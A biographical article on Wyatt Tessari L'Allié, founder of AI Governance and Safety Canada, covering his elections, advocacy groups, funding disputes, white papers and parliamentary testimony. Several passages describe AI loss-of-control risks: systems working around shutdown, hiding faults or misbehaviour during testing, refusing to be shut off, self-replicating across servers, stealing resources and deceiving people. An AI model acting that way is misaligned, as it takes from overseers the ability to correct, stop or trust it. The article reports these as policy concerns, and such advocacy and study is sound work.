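# Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of AI Governance and Safety Canada

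## What did Wyatt Tessari L'Allié do before he founded AIGS Canada?

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié is a Canadian advocate on artificial intelligence policy and the founder and executive director of AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada), a nonpartisan not-for-profit that presses the federal government to prepare for AI more capable than people. The group publishes policy recommendations, briefs parliamentarians and connects Canadians who want to work on the problem. AIGS Canada's *Who we are* divides these activities into movement-building and advocacy. Before founding the group, Tessari L'Allié was an engineer, made a film, campaigned on climate change and ran for office three times. Much of the public information about those years comes from him, through interviews, forum posts and speaker biographies, with election returns the main exception.

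Smarter-than-human AI, which he also calls superintelligence or ASI, is AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do most of that work about as well as people can. He argued in AIGS Canada's *AIGS launches new Coalition for Responsible AI* that it is "only a matter of time" before AI overtakes people in every domain, because human intelligence stays the same while AI keeps improving. That follows if the improvement doesn't level off first, but the argument doesn't include a date.

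The danger he stresses most is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. An operator can usually switch off and repair ordinary software when it goes wrong. An AI system that plans better than its operators might anticipate the attempt and work around it, or hide the fault until it can't be repaired. In his 2026 history of the group, *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, he lists this with two other problems: keeping the most powerful tools away from people who would misuse them, and sharing the benefits widely enough.

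### Engineering, a student film and three elections

Tessari L'Allié wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as WyattTessari, that he has a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and its members took up AI risk early.) In a 2013 interview with Burnaby Now, *Wyatt Tessari, Green candidate for Burnaby-Edmonds*, he said he was 26, had moved to Burnaby, a city next to Vancouver, two years earlier to start his career, and had worked as an engineer since. He didn't name his university or employer. He also said he went to school in France as a child, at first without knowing the language, and he later listed fluent French among his qualifications for national politics.

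In 2013, the accomplishment he was proudest of was a feature-length film he had made as a student. He brought together a team of 30 fellow students, and they spent three years doing everything themselves, from the script to the editing and the soundtrack. He did not give the film's title, but he called the project his first leadership challenge. It is probably also why his later biographies call him a "filmmaker". Working with a large group of students on one project for three years seems like better preparation for running a volunteer organization than anything he has reported about his engineering job.

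His first candidacy came in the federal election of May 2011, for the Green Party of Canada in Mégantic–L'Érable, a Quebec riding (electoral district). Elections Canada's *Past results* lists him fifth of six candidates, with 655 of 44,634 valid votes, or 1.5%. The Conservative Christian Paradis won with 49.1%. L'Écho de Frontenac (2011), a local paper, reported that week that the only candidate who finished behind him had tried to withdraw, but too late to be left off the printed ballots. It also reported that the Greens had lost some ground in the riding, and that the second-place New Democrat had been conspicuously absent from the campaign and spoke only English. She still took 26.3%, on a wave of support for her party across Quebec. Given that wave, his result is weak evidence of his efforts as a candidate. The Canadian Elections Database's *Wyatt Tessari* entry gives his profession as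 student, which would fit 2011, just before or around his move to British Columbia.

He then ran twice in Burnaby. In the provincial election of May 2013, he ran for the Green Party of British Columbia in Burnaby-Edmonds and won 1,573 votes, or 8.7%, his best result. In the federal election of October 2015, he won 1,306 votes in Burnaby South, or 2.8%, according to Elections Database's *Wyatt Tessari*.

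As a candidate in 2013, he told Burnaby Now that politicians in general are good at attending to what people want right now and bad at thinking ahead. He was 26 and hoped to spend 20 years in politics, so he said he had to take the future seriously or live with the consequences, and that this made him "more accountable for the future than older politicians are". The argument explains why a young politician would care about the future, but it is weaker on accountability. A young member of the legislature answers to the same voters at the same elections as an old one, and his age doesn't protect him if those voters prefer present benefits. He later ran into the same difficulty with AI.

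All these returns carry the name Wyatt Tessari, without L'Allié, so it is an inference, though a safe one, that the Green candidate and the founder of AIGS Canada are the same man. On the forum, WyattTessari introduced himself as a mechanical engineer, a French speaker, a former climate advocate and a three-time candidate, and the databases list exactly three candidacies under that name. He used the same account to answer readers of a book draft that he had signed Wyatt Tessari L'Allié. FWD50's speaker biography, *Wyatt Tessari L'Allié*, describes the head of AIGS Canada as a former engineer, filmmaker and climate advocate, which fits the man Burnaby Now interviewed.

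### From climate to AI

Little public information is available about his climate work outside elections. When a forum user asked about his political experience, he pointed to a speech he gave at a climate rally in 2015. By about 2017 he was calling himself a former climate advocate and no longer belonged to any party, so this phase seems to have ended between those dates. He wrote that he had learned "the hard way" how difficult it is to get a complex global challenge into political debate, and that he meant to apply that lesson to AI.

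Tessari L'Allié later wrote that in 2015 he learned about AGI, existential risks (those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and other disruptions that digital technology might bring. He stepped back to work out, for his own sake, what he should be campaigning for and why. By his account, he then spent four years on research and thinking. His last candidacy was in October 2015, and he did not say whether he came across these ideas before, during or after that campaign, or who or what introduced him to them.

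Climate change, his earlier cause, and advanced AI are both global problems that no single country can solve. The worst harms from both lie beyond the next election, so his 2013 argument applies to AI almost unchanged. But he knew that someone campaigning on AGI lacked the decades of policy research and the broad public support that climate campaigners had in 2015, which limited what an advocate could ask for.

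### The Centre for Human Success

Before the four years were up, apparently in 2017, he founded the Centre for Human Success in Toronto, a nonprofit that set out to build a political movement around AI safety and the loss of jobs to machines. His reasoning came from climate politics. There was plenty of research on climate policy, but the United States had little actual policy because the political process stood in the way. AI might go the same way unless somebody worked on the politics early. The Centre's model was 350.org, the climate campaign network.

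The group's seven volunteers, one of them full-time, had run more than a dozen events in three months for $700. By the end of June 2018, they wanted a community of at least 5,000 people in Canada and enough money for two full-time staff, with a fundraising goal of $75,000. They planned to host all-candidates' debates in the Ontario election, hand out scorecards to the parties, and petition the Canadian government to start global talks on managing AI risks. They hoped the petition would get over 2,000 signatures in three months. The largest earlier AI petition they had found on Change.org had fewer than 500.

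The Centre's topics followed the electoral calendar. WyattTessari explained that it would begin with technological unemployment, using it to experiment and to build capacity and a network before taking on superintelligence. Ontario would vote in 2018, and provinces have more jurisdiction over labour policy. The federal election would come in 2019, and foreign policy and global governance are federal matters. The petition fits this sequence badly, since it would have raised global AI risk with the public in early 2018, before the Ontario vote.

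Forum users were polite but wary. William_S worried that entering the debate early might make it serious sooner, which could do harm (*All of WyattTessari's Comments + Replies*). He suggested first building skills and contacts by working on issues already in politics, such as basic income, then moving to AI once other groups had raised it. Kirsten asked what experience the team had in handling sensitive issues or framing political debates. Dony asked whether the founders had consulted AI safety organizations and how they would find out if the Centre was doing more harm than good. Others had heard people say that such public outreach might politicize the issue.

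He acknowledged to Kirsten that the team's political experience was his own. He answered most of the others by arguing that the debate would come regardless, since Elon Musk was already issuing warnings, books and TED talks were multiplying, and the public would eventually grasp the stakes. He thought the best a small group could do was to start early, frame the issue constructively for people across the political spectrum, and give them useful outlets for their concern, such as petitions. He granted that there were risks, including fear, misunderstanding, backlash and takeover by strong personalities or related causes, but said "they exist anyway". He also argued that there was no time to wait for a perfect message and that some messiness had to be tolerated.

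Tessari L'Allié was right to predict in this reply that the public debate about AI would come. Public concern did arrive, and it did not depend on the Centre. But William_S's point was about timing, and whether advocates with no settled policies might make the debate worse by hurrying it. The inevitability of the debate only partly answers that. The plan to start with jobs was a better answer, and Tessari L'Allié rightly said it resembled what William_S had proposed. His answer to Dony's last question was the weakest. He listed feedback from experts, popular support and "ongoing critical thought", but no result that would have led the group to stop, though he called the question a tough one and asked for better ideas. One forum user who later spoke with him and a colleague came away more confident that they would think about the downside risks, but still not convinced that the plan was a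 useful direction.

The group was also unsure what to demand. When asked what government action he wanted, Tessari L'Allié said this was still being defined and named only three broad areas: technology governance, societal resilience and global coordination. The plan's one concrete request of government was a petition for global talks, and it is not clear that the petition ever opened for signatures.

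It is also unclear how the Centre ended. On its Meetup page, the Centre for Human Success describes itself as a Toronto community for discussing "the really big issues", among them AI, human enhancement, unemployment and climate, and for asking what success would look like this century. The page doesn't mention the debates, scorecards or petition. It had 607 members in January 2026, but joining a Meetup group takes only a click, so the number indicates reach more than activity. The organization had set out to influence votes, but seems to have become a discussion group. Tessari L'Allié's 2026 history of AIGS Canada starts in 2022 and doesn't mention the Centre.

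### A political book

Tessari L'Allié also wrote a short book during those years. Probably in 2019, he posted an untitled third draft to the Effective Altruism Forum and asked readers for blunt feedback, including whether they would vote for a party that ran on its platform. He introduced himself as "a former and future politician" and described the text as primarily a political document, meant as a call to action for a global audience and the basis for any later political engagement of his own. The draft is very likely an earlier version of *A Path Forward This Century*, a book credited to him in his FWD50 biography.

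The draft's three parts were a ranking of global issues, a new political narrative, and a rough sketch of the direction the world should take. He ranked the issues by their long-run effect. He thought the transition to the digital age was as large a change as the move from hunting and gathering to farming, or from farming to industry, so it mattered more to the long-term future than even large recurring problems, such as terrorism that does not threaten human survival. His narrative, which he called "life stewardship", put the continuation of life ahead of everything else, including the relief of extreme suffering. He said he had not reached this conclusion lightly. One of the chapters he cited in its defence is titled "First you must exist", which suggests the reasoning that nothing else people value is possible unless someone is alive to enjoy it.

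One reader rejected the ranking outright, saying they would rather die than be uploaded to a computer. They also thought it trivialized people's fears to rank terrorism and the collapse of nations level with healthcare and below an aging population. The remark about uploading points to the weakness in the argument. Existence may be necessary for every other good, but it does not follow that more existence is always worth having, or that preserving life should take priority over preventing its worst miseries. Tessari L'Allié thanked the reader and referred them to the relevant chapters.

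A friendlier reader, Matt, found the writing clear and "life stewardship" a reasonable enough lens, but thought the text could perhaps be cut by more than half. He also thought it engaged little with the moral and political philosophers who had struggled with some of these questions for centuries. Tessari L'Allié accepted this criticism, since he had no formal training in philosophy, ethics or politics, "just a bachelor's in engineering", and thought of teaming up with people who had doctorates. Shortening the text was harder, because readers new to AGI were asking for more examples and explanation, while effective altruists could probably skip the whole first part.

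In 2021 he moved to Ottawa to turn this thinking into advocacy. By the following summer he had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruism fund, to "connect, expand and enable" the AI safety community in Canada, as he announced in *New Canada AI Safety & Governance community* (2022).

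## How did he start AIGS Canada and keep it going?

Tessari L'Allié began with a personal grant, because there was no organization yet to receive one. The Long-Term Future Fund awarded him US$87,000 in May 2022, listed under "Wyatt Tessari" in its grantmaking report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In February 2023 the fund gave him another US$17,000 as a three-month stipend to continue organizing. The report lists both grants in a table without the fund managers' reasons. The fund had raised its standard for funding at the end of 2022, when money for such projects became scarcer, so the second grant is modest evidence that the managers liked what he had done with the first.

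His own 2026 history of the group is the main source for most of what happened next and nearly all of the finances. He wrote it for effective altruists and ended it with an appeal for donors, so he had a reason to play up both the hardship and the success. He also admits several failures, and those parts are easier to trust.

In the summer of 2022, by his count, Canada had a couple of local meetups and a few dozen people who worried about AGI and wanted to do something about it. That August he introduced himself on the Effective Altruism Forum as Wyatt, the new "field-builder" for Canada, someone who recruits and connects people in a young field. He could already offer them a Slack chat server, an events calendar and a monthly newsletter. The aim was to make Canada a net positive force in the world as AI transformed it.

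While looking for people, he met Mario Gibney, the founder of the Toronto AI Safety Meetup, who became his co-founder. Evan Murphy, an AI safety researcher in Vancouver, and Briana Brownell, who had founded an AI startup in Saskatoon, joined them on an interim board. They chose a name, went to as many AI conferences as they could and prepared to incorporate.

Tessari L'Allié and Gibney (2023) announced the launch on April 1, 2023, in *AIGS Canada Announces The Launch Of Its Not-For-Profit To Advance AI Governance*, while Tessari L'Allié's history gives April 4 as the day of incorporation. Both dates can be right, since a press release can go out before the paperwork is finished. He was already speaking for the group on March 29, when, according to AIGS Canada's *News*, he put out a statement about an open letter released that day by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. The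 letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

### Why he looked for Canadian money

In the press release, the founders said they would spend the first year growing the community while also lobbying the government. The lobbying made money harder to find. A community organizer could live on an effective altruism grant, but Tessari L'Allié concluded that an organization trying to influence Ottawa could not, for two reasons. The usual funders of AI safety work, above all Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, were American, and taking their money would expose the group to charges of foreign interference. They were also charities, so they could not pay for the group's core work, which was political.

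The legal reason is narrower than the political one, since charities can still pay for offices, research and events. Some American money did reach AI safety work in Canada this way. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Canada Toronto Coworking Space* describes a grant of C$183,518 for a one-year lease on an office for about fifteen people. AIGS Canada later applied for grants to cover the apolitical part of its work. The worry about foreign interference rules out much more, because critics could object to American money whatever it paid for. This was a judgment about credibility, and within months a journalist asked him about this issue.

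The decision left AIGS Canada dependent on individual donors, in a country where few people had heard of its cause. A first fundraiser among 50 members of the community had modest success. He and Gibney brought in contractors for operations and communications and sought press coverage, since the pause letter had put AI risk in the news. He calls an op-ed in the Toronto Star, a major daily newspaper, a highlight of that period. In July and August 2023 they had promising talks with two large donors, but neither gave money. They ended the contracts and Gibney had to step back, though AIGS Canada still listed him as co-founder and adviser in late 2025.

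After his grant ran out in April, Tessari L'Allié carried on as the only staff member, without pay, and took on personal debt to do it. The group could still get people to give their time. Three AI experts formed a board of advisers in October, and in December the group expanded its board of directors, as AIGS Canada's *News* reported. Gordon Vala-Webb became the chair. That autumn the group also published its first white paper and sent Parliament detailed amendments to the AI and Data Act. This work took expertise and long hours but little money, which may be why the group could keep writing about policy after it lost its contractors.

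### The Logic's article

On October 21, 2023, Tessari L'Allié spoke at an AI safety and ethics rally on Parliament Hill. About 20 people came, in the rain, while a larger, unrelated demonstration went on nearby. The rally was one of a handful around the world that day where protesters demanded a ban on creating superintelligent AI. He said AIGS Canada wasn't calling for a pause in AI development, but that he shared the concerns of those who were.

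The scene appears in *Doom, Inc.*, a long investigation by Claire Brownell (2023) for The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet. *Doom, Inc.* argued that the public warnings about AI were part of a coordinated and well-funded effort to convince lawmakers and the public that AI could end humanity. Much of its evidence was about links between organizations. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which had published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, had both received money from Open Philanthropy. The institute replied that it had received none since 2020. Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, told Brownell that he had read the movement's main authors and found no argument there, only people using "all the levers to generate fear".

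Brownell also reported that one of the books that turned Tessari L'Allié from climate change to AI was *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited. In one of its essays, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that assuming a superintelligent AI would be friendly was a path to catastrophe. Both men are central to the movement Brownell was describing. When Brownell asked about criticism of effective altruism, Tessari L'Allié laughed, said it was "entirely valid to question the motives of people", and called most of the effective altruists he had met "well-meaning nerds".

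Brownell reported both of Tessari L'Allié's grants but dated both to 2022, when the fund had made the second in February 2023. Tessari L'Allié answered that the grants were for individuals, that small and medium-sized donors funded AIGS Canada, and that it accepted no foreign funding.

He was correct on the first point. The fund's list names him, and AIGS Canada did not legally exist when the fund made either award. But the fund was paying him to do the organizing that led to AIGS Canada, and he was living on that money in 2022, when he says the group launched. Bergal and colleagues reported that Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the fund's money that year. If that share applied equally to every grant, about US$39,000 of his first grant came from the American grantmaker whose money he thought a lobbying group should avoid. That is relevant even if nobody acted improperly, because a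 member of Parliament who heard that AIGS Canada took no foreign money would have had a true but incomplete account of how it started.

AIGS Canada responded the day after the article came out, in *AIGS's rebuttal to The Logic's article "Doom Inc."*. It conceded that the organization and its founder had come out "relatively unscathed", but objected to the insinuation that people who worry about AI safety have bad motives. It also complained that Brownell had criticized the funders without discussing the dangers they were trying to reduce. This is partly fair. The article gives far more space to the movement's philosophies and donors than to whether the concern is correct, which donors' motives can't settle. But it does summarize Yudkowsky's case for working out how to align AI with human values before building it, so it is an exaggeration to say the article leaves out the reasons for concern.

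They also wrote, without giving a source, that funding to make AI more capable is 100 times the funding to make it safe. If the ratio is right, it puts "well-funded" in perspective, but it doesn't answer Brownell's question about who pays for the advocacy.

They said that the founders had "often interacted" with effective altruists but that the movement did not control AIGS Canada. That denial is plausible, since the grants had ended months earlier and the group was relying on other donations. But "interacted" understates their ties to a movement whose fund had paid the executive director US$104,000. They also left the grants out of the rebuttal. Brownell had already printed the figures, so they would have lost nothing by acknowledging them.

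By the time the article appeared, "well-funded" did not describe AIGS Canada, even if it described the wider movement. The group had no paid staff, and its director was borrowing money to stay in the job.

### From a national conversation to an election campaign

Donations over Christmas 2023 were modest too. In early 2024 Tessari L'Allié looked for a project that would be useful in itself and that companies or unions might sponsor. The project, which he called the National Conversation on AI, was to start with a pilot series of events where Canadians could talk about where AI was heading and what future they wanted. Several universities and civil society groups were interested, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed it. After five months of work it had no major sponsor, and the group shelved it.

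Bengio's endorsement gave the idea scientific credibility, but a company or union would have wanted some benefit from sponsoring open-ended public discussions, and it is hard to see what that would have been. Tessari L'Allié didn't give up on the idea, and a year later he was asking the government to hold such discussions itself.

By the summer he was again about to run out of money, but two new donors gave just enough to keep him on full-time. So many volunteers also began to arrive that the group had to set up an intake process. The most important was Kathrin Gardhouse, a Toronto lawyer with a doctorate in philosophy, who took on one project after another and soon became policy lead and then a director. With her there, the policy work no longer depended on the founder alone.

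In September 2024 he and the board changed strategy because they had come to think that even good policy recommendations were too easy for a government to ignore. Polls pointed to a Conservative victory in the election expected in the fall of 2025. They thought neither Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, nor Justin Trudeau, the prime minister, would act on arguments without public pressure, so they set out to create that pressure. The Coalition for Responsible AI was meant to gather everyone in Canada who cared about the issue, attract press and donors, and force politicians to address AI during the campaign.

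Supporters launched it on January 28, 2025, with simultaneous events in four cities. In its press release, AIGS Canada pointed out that members of Parliament had asked 14 questions about AI during Question Period in the last session, compared with 141 about supply management, the quota system that protects Canadian dairy and poultry farmers. It also cited a poll in which 68% of respondents feared that AI would be a danger to humans in the long term. The numbers suggest a gap between what people worry about and what their representatives raise. That gap may be hard to close, because dairy farmers are organized and know what they would lose without the quotas, while people who tell a pollster that AI is a long-term danger may never vote on it.

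In an interview in *AI @ A Crossroads* (Nichol, 2025), Tessari L'Allié said that members of all parties had asked thoughtful questions when he testified on the AI and Data Act, but that the bill never became a priority because voters hadn't spoken up much about AI. The Coalition was meant to get them to do so. It was his second attempt, after the Centre for Human Success, to build a public campaign around an election. He told Nichol that the federal and Ontario elections of 2025 were "likely the last ones before smarter than human AI". In his 2026 account of the same period, he writes more cautiously, saying only that this had seemed very plausible for the federal election.

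The campaign failed, and he says so plainly. After Trudeau resigned, his successor, Mark Carney, called an early election, which left the Coalition three months to prepare instead of ten. Donald Trump had returned to the White House, and the election became a contest over who could best stand up to him, overshadowing even the cost of living, normally a major issue. He also blames himself and a communications vendor that got the Coalition little coverage, especially in English. As the only full-time employee, he was stretched too thin, and he writes that he underperformed.

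The timing was bad luck, and no small group could have competed with Trump for attention that spring. But a fall election would not have solved the lack of staff. More time might have helped him find volunteers and press contacts, but he would still have been running a national campaign and an organization at once, with too little money for either. The Coalition also had less backing than its name suggested. The press release called it a citizen initiative, while his history describes it as primarily a communications campaign by AIGS Canada. It had no large member organizations, such as unions or professional associations, so it had to build an audience from nothing.

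By late 2025, AIGS Canada's *Our Work* described the Coalition as paused and the group as open to partners for a relaunch. In spring 2026, Tessari L'Allié wrote that a volunteer, Shivangi Pandey, had offered to relaunch the Coalition later that year with a new vision.

### An empty account

After the election the group applied for several important grants, and by mid-2025 it had won none of them. He says this was largely because it could only ask for money for the apolitical part of its work. The donors who had rescued it the year before had no more to give. He and Vala-Webb, the board chair, discussed what to do if the group went bankrupt.

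They decided to produce one more white paper, even if it was the last thing the group did. This reversed the strategy behind the Coalition, which had said in its press release that policy would not be enough. Tessari L'Allié attributes the reversal to the change of prime minister. Carney had managed global crises as a central banker, and Tessari L'Allié got the impression from his book *Values* that Carney cared more about arguments than about public sentiment. If so, a good plan that reached him through trusted advisers might do more than a publicity campaign. A politician's own book is weak evidence of how he will govern, but the decision made sense even if Tessari L'Allié had misjudged Carney. The existing white paper needed an update anyway, and Tessari L'Allié thought it was the best thing to raise money for.

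On September 1, 2025, AIGS Canada's bank account and Tessari L'Allié's own accounts were empty, and the group owed a vendor C$4,000. It had just sent what it expected to be its last fundraising email, built around the white paper. It raised C$20,000 the next day and another C$20,000 over the next few weeks. Together, these sums made up about half of its 2025 revenue of about C$80,000, which was twice the 2024 figure.

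These are small sums for a national organization. His first personal grant, at US$87,000, was more than AIGS Canada took in during all of 2025. Some of the organization's money paid for a temporary part-time outreach coordinator, who made sure that hundreds of emails and follow-ups reached members of Parliament. Dozens of meetings and six invitations to testify followed. If his account of the sequence is right, a few months of part-time help got the group more access to Parliament than he had managed on his own in two years, though the recent white paper and a new government consultation on AI also helped.

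By spring 2026 the group had earned or received pledges of C$150,000 for the year. It said it had connected 1,500 Canadians online and through events since it began, and that more than 700 people had signed up to volunteer. He was still its only full-time employee. He writes that even the best volunteers either have only a few hours a week or are between jobs and leave when they find one. The rest of the team works remotely across five time zones and two languages. He calls the lack of full-time colleagues the greatest challenge of those years, ahead of the financial crises. Because he had none, his health problems, which he says slowed him significantly more than once, also slowed the whole organization.

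A former adviser to a senator who works on AI commented on Tessari L'Allié's history that AIGS Canada's work had come up in that job, and that they would have assumed the group had more people and money. That impression helps a lobbying group with politicians, but it may make fundraising harder, since donors tend to give less to an organization that seems to be doing fine.

A job posting from later in 2026, AIGS Canada's *Head of Communications*, reports over 800 volunteer sign-ups. It credits the group's first four years to Tessari L'Allié and a team of volunteers, and offers a position "now that we have some funding". Contractors had handled communications in 2023 until the money ran out, and an outside vendor had done the job badly in 2025.

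## What has he asked Canada to do about AI, and what came of it?

AIGS Canada published its first white paper, *Governing AI*, on October 18, 2023, soon after it had let its contractors go. *Governing AI* recommended five things for the federal government to do by the end of June 2024. The first was to create a central AI agency, meaning a team of experts in the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The team would keep leaders informed, talk to the provinces and coordinate other departments. The other four were more than $500 million for research on AI safety and governance, Canadian support for global talks, a better AI and Data Act, and a national conversation on AI. Tessari L'Allié later failed to find a sponsor for the national conversation.

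AIGS Canada's June 2024 update, *Governing AI* (2024), kept most of the list but called for a full Ministry of AI instead of an agency. The group wanted a ministry because Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the industry department, was responsible for promoting AI and was about to become responsible for regulating it too. By then the government had set aside $50 million for an AI safety institute, a tenth of what the group wanted for research, and the group called it insufficient. The group also asked Canada to host talks on AI governance during its 2025 G7 presidency.

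### The AI and Data Act

The AI and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have put special duties on "high-impact" AI systems. In November 2023 the industry minister proposed to define these systems by their use, such as hiring. Tessari L'Allié welcomed many of the minister's changes but thought this one left a gap, because some abilities are dangerous whatever the system is used for. His examples in AIGS Canada's *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024) were active deception and unprompted self-modification. If a system rewrites itself without instructions, its developer's earlier safety checks may no longer apply.

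When a member of Parliament asked him in 2026 which abilities he still wanted to prohibit, he added refusing to be shut off, stealing resources to finish a task, and self-replication. In his example of self-replication, a system copies itself to other servers to do its job more reliably. Turning off the first server then no longer stops it.

The bill also applied only to systems on the market or in use in interprovincial or international trade. He wanted it to cover research too, since a dangerous ability can appear in a laboratory before there is a product to sell. He asked the committee to remove the exemptions for government, national security, political parties and open-source AI. He wanted the regulator to be able to make rules without waiting for cabinet, with oversight from Parliament. He also wanted the law to identify the person in each company who was legally liable.

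Regulating what AI systems can do fits his worry about loss of control better than regulating how people use them, but it is harder to enforce. A developer may not know that a model can deceive people until someone tests it, so a ban would depend on good tests. Most of the leading laboratories are outside Canada, so Canadian inspectors could not have entered them.

He had testified in person on Bill C-27 before the House of Commons industry committee on January 29, 2024. According to AIGS Canada's *“Canada’s on us” L’Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*, he told members that a smarter-than-human AI system in the wrong hands could design weapons of mass destruction, and that if such a system came to treat people as a threat, it could not be stopped. On February 22, CBC's *The National* interviewed him about deepfakes, after AIGS Canada signed an open letter on disrupting the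 deepfake supply chain.

In his March 2024 brief, he urged the committee not to give up on the bill, saying Canadians "do not have the luxury of waiting for another bill". The bill was still in committee when Trudeau suspended Parliament in January 2025, which killed it.

### An hour with the ethics committee

The third white paper, *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L'Allié, 2025), came out on October 21, 2025. In it, he warned that leading laboratories could build smarter-than-human AI in as little as one to three years and that governments might have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place. Six days later he appeared before the Canadian Heritage committee, which was studying AI and the creative industries (House of Commons of Canada, *CHPC Committee Meeting*, 2025). According to AIGS Canada's one-line summary, he told the committee that the effects on artists were an early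 sign of effects on everyone else.

The fullest account of his views is his testimony to the House ethics committee on January 26, 2026. He had the first hour to himself because bad roads had delayed the other witness (House of Commons of Canada, *ETHI Committee Meeting*, 2026).

He began by saying that OpenAI, Google and others were racing to build AI smarter than people, and admitted that they would not know how to control it. He argued that the world eventually recovers from a tragedy like a nuclear meltdown, but that people were not guaranteed to regain control if a smarter-than-human system came to treat them as an obstacle and acted against them. No country could manage the race on its own, he said, and most of the companies in it were outside Canada. He concluded that Canada should start preparing now, in ways that would also help with the harms AI was already causing.

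He made four recommendations, all from the white paper. The first was to make AI a cabinet-level priority, as governments did with COVID in 2020, and to work with the opposition and the provinces. In the paper he had asked for a permanent task force chaired by the prime minister. The second was to lead global talks and prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative. The third was to build resilience at home by supporting displaced workers, banning deepfakes and protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The fourth was to hold public hearings across the country on the big decisions, such as whether to automate all work once machines can do it.

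Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what evidence justified urgent federal action and how the government could avoid making policy out of fear. Tessari L'Allié listed early warning signs, including chatbots that had talked teenagers into suicide and record levels of scams. He didn't think these justified a whole-of-government response in themselves, but thought they mattered because of where AI was heading. His evidence for that direction was the companies' stated goals, their chief executives' forecasts and the engineers who had left and become whistle-blowers. He also said that fear should not paralyze anyone and that AI had many good uses.

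He could have given a stronger answer. Chief executives who raise money on the promise of powerful AI have a financial interest in predicting it, and he told the committee that he was a generalist who defers to experts. Later in the hour he said that self-modification and theft of resources were starting to appear in test settings, but he didn't describe a test. In the second hour, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, gave the kind of evidence Barrett had been asking for. He told members that the company's own research had found AI systems learning to hide misbehaviour during testing.

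Barrett also thought Parliament might have to deal with present harms first, including sexual deepfakes of children. Tessari L'Allié supported both tougher criminal law and duties for technology companies. Canada can't easily stop a teenager in a Russian basement from making a deepfake, he said, but it can require Google to take the image down quickly. He also supported labelling AI content, though he admitted that someone could get around it by taking a photo of a labelled text.

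Barrett's time ran out before they could discuss which problem should come first. Some of the white paper's measures would help with both, since better cyberdefences are useful against current criminals and future AI. But cabinet has limited time, and although Tessari L'Allié wanted ministers to reassess the priority of their other files, he didn't say which ones should wait.

Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois thought the plan did too little. He asked whether defending against increasingly powerful systems was a losing strategy unless someone eventually stopped their development. Tessari L'Allié answered "Absolutely" and said that stronger defences would help for a while, but that no country could defend itself alone against an AI system that could foresee and thwart its plans. Thériault then asked why Canada shouldn't simply negotiate a global ban. Tessari L'Allié replied that if companies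 in downtown Montreal or Toronto were building a nuclear technology that endangered everyone around them, the government would send in the police. He said it should also put smarter-than-human AI on hold, at least until people knew how to build it safely.

This went further than his earlier positions. In 2023 he had told a reporter that AIGS Canada wasn't calling for a pause, and the white paper listed a global pause as one option for the talks to consider, alongside a shared international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. The police comparison makes the case for stopping easy to understand, but it leaves out the hard part, which is that the world has no equivalent of Montreal's police force, with its authority over everyone in the city. He acknowledged this when he said that every country would have to take part.

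### Acting on two to five years, hoping for 20

Thériault also asked about the 18-month warning. Tessari L'Allié said that the future was hard to predict. The world might have 10 to 20 years with luck, but it was also possible, though unlikely, that a laboratory would unveil something close to superintelligence the next day. He said the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were talking about two to five years, and other experts about one to three. He hoped they were wrong, but thought a responsible government had to prepare for the shorter timelines.

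The argument for precaution works well for modest preparations. If superintelligence is 20 years away, a draft treaty and better cyberdefences will still be useful, while a government that waits and gets only three years can't recover the lost time. He also told Barrett that global solutions are very slow to put in place, so Canada would need to start soon even on a 20-year timeline. This may be his best point, since it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. The argument is weaker for drastic steps, such as reorganizing the whole government or stopping a technology that could improve medicine. Those steps are much harder to justify if superintelligence is decades away, so the forecast matters for them.

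In January 2024 he told the industry committee that many leading experts expected human-level AI in as little as two to five years, and that engineers at the leading laboratories put the chance of it arriving that year at 5–10%. It didn't arrive that year, as those odds would suggest. But he gave MPs the same two-to-five-year range in January 2026, when the earliest date in his first forecast had already come, so a sceptical MP could fairly ask when the range would start to shrink.

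The 2024 range still runs to January 2029, however, and events in 2026 have made short timelines more believable. By November, Scott (2026) had reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that AI had made a decade's worth of progress in mathematics in recent months and that rogue agents had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments. A rough chart in the white paper puts artificial general intelligence at 2027 and superintelligence at 2029, both with question marks.

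### Would the United States and China agree?

Gurbux Saini, a Liberal, doubted that the United States, China and Russia cared about anything except staying on top. Tessari L'Allié answered that they too were vulnerable to AI, and added, "That's where our opening is." He had earlier told Thériault that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would have to collaborate at some point, or lose.

Shared danger will bring the two sides together only if they see it in roughly the same way. A president who thinks any superintelligence will probably escape control has good reason to prefer a halt on both sides to a race, while one who thinks the risk is small and the winner will dominate the century has good reason to keep racing. Tessari L'Allié had written of a "potentially decisive first-mover advantage", and also that a global pause would need more cooperation, verification and enforcement than the world has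 ever managed. Even if both leaders wanted to stop, each would need a way to check that the other had.

He expects the great powers to sign when a crisis hits, but he opened his testimony by warning that the world might not get a second chance. His strategy therefore also depends on a crisis frightening enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but mild enough to recover from. That could happen, since he expects mass layoffs and AI-powered attacks before any loss of control. But layoffs would also show how much money AI can make, and a successful cyberattack would show how useful it is in war. Either might speed up the race.

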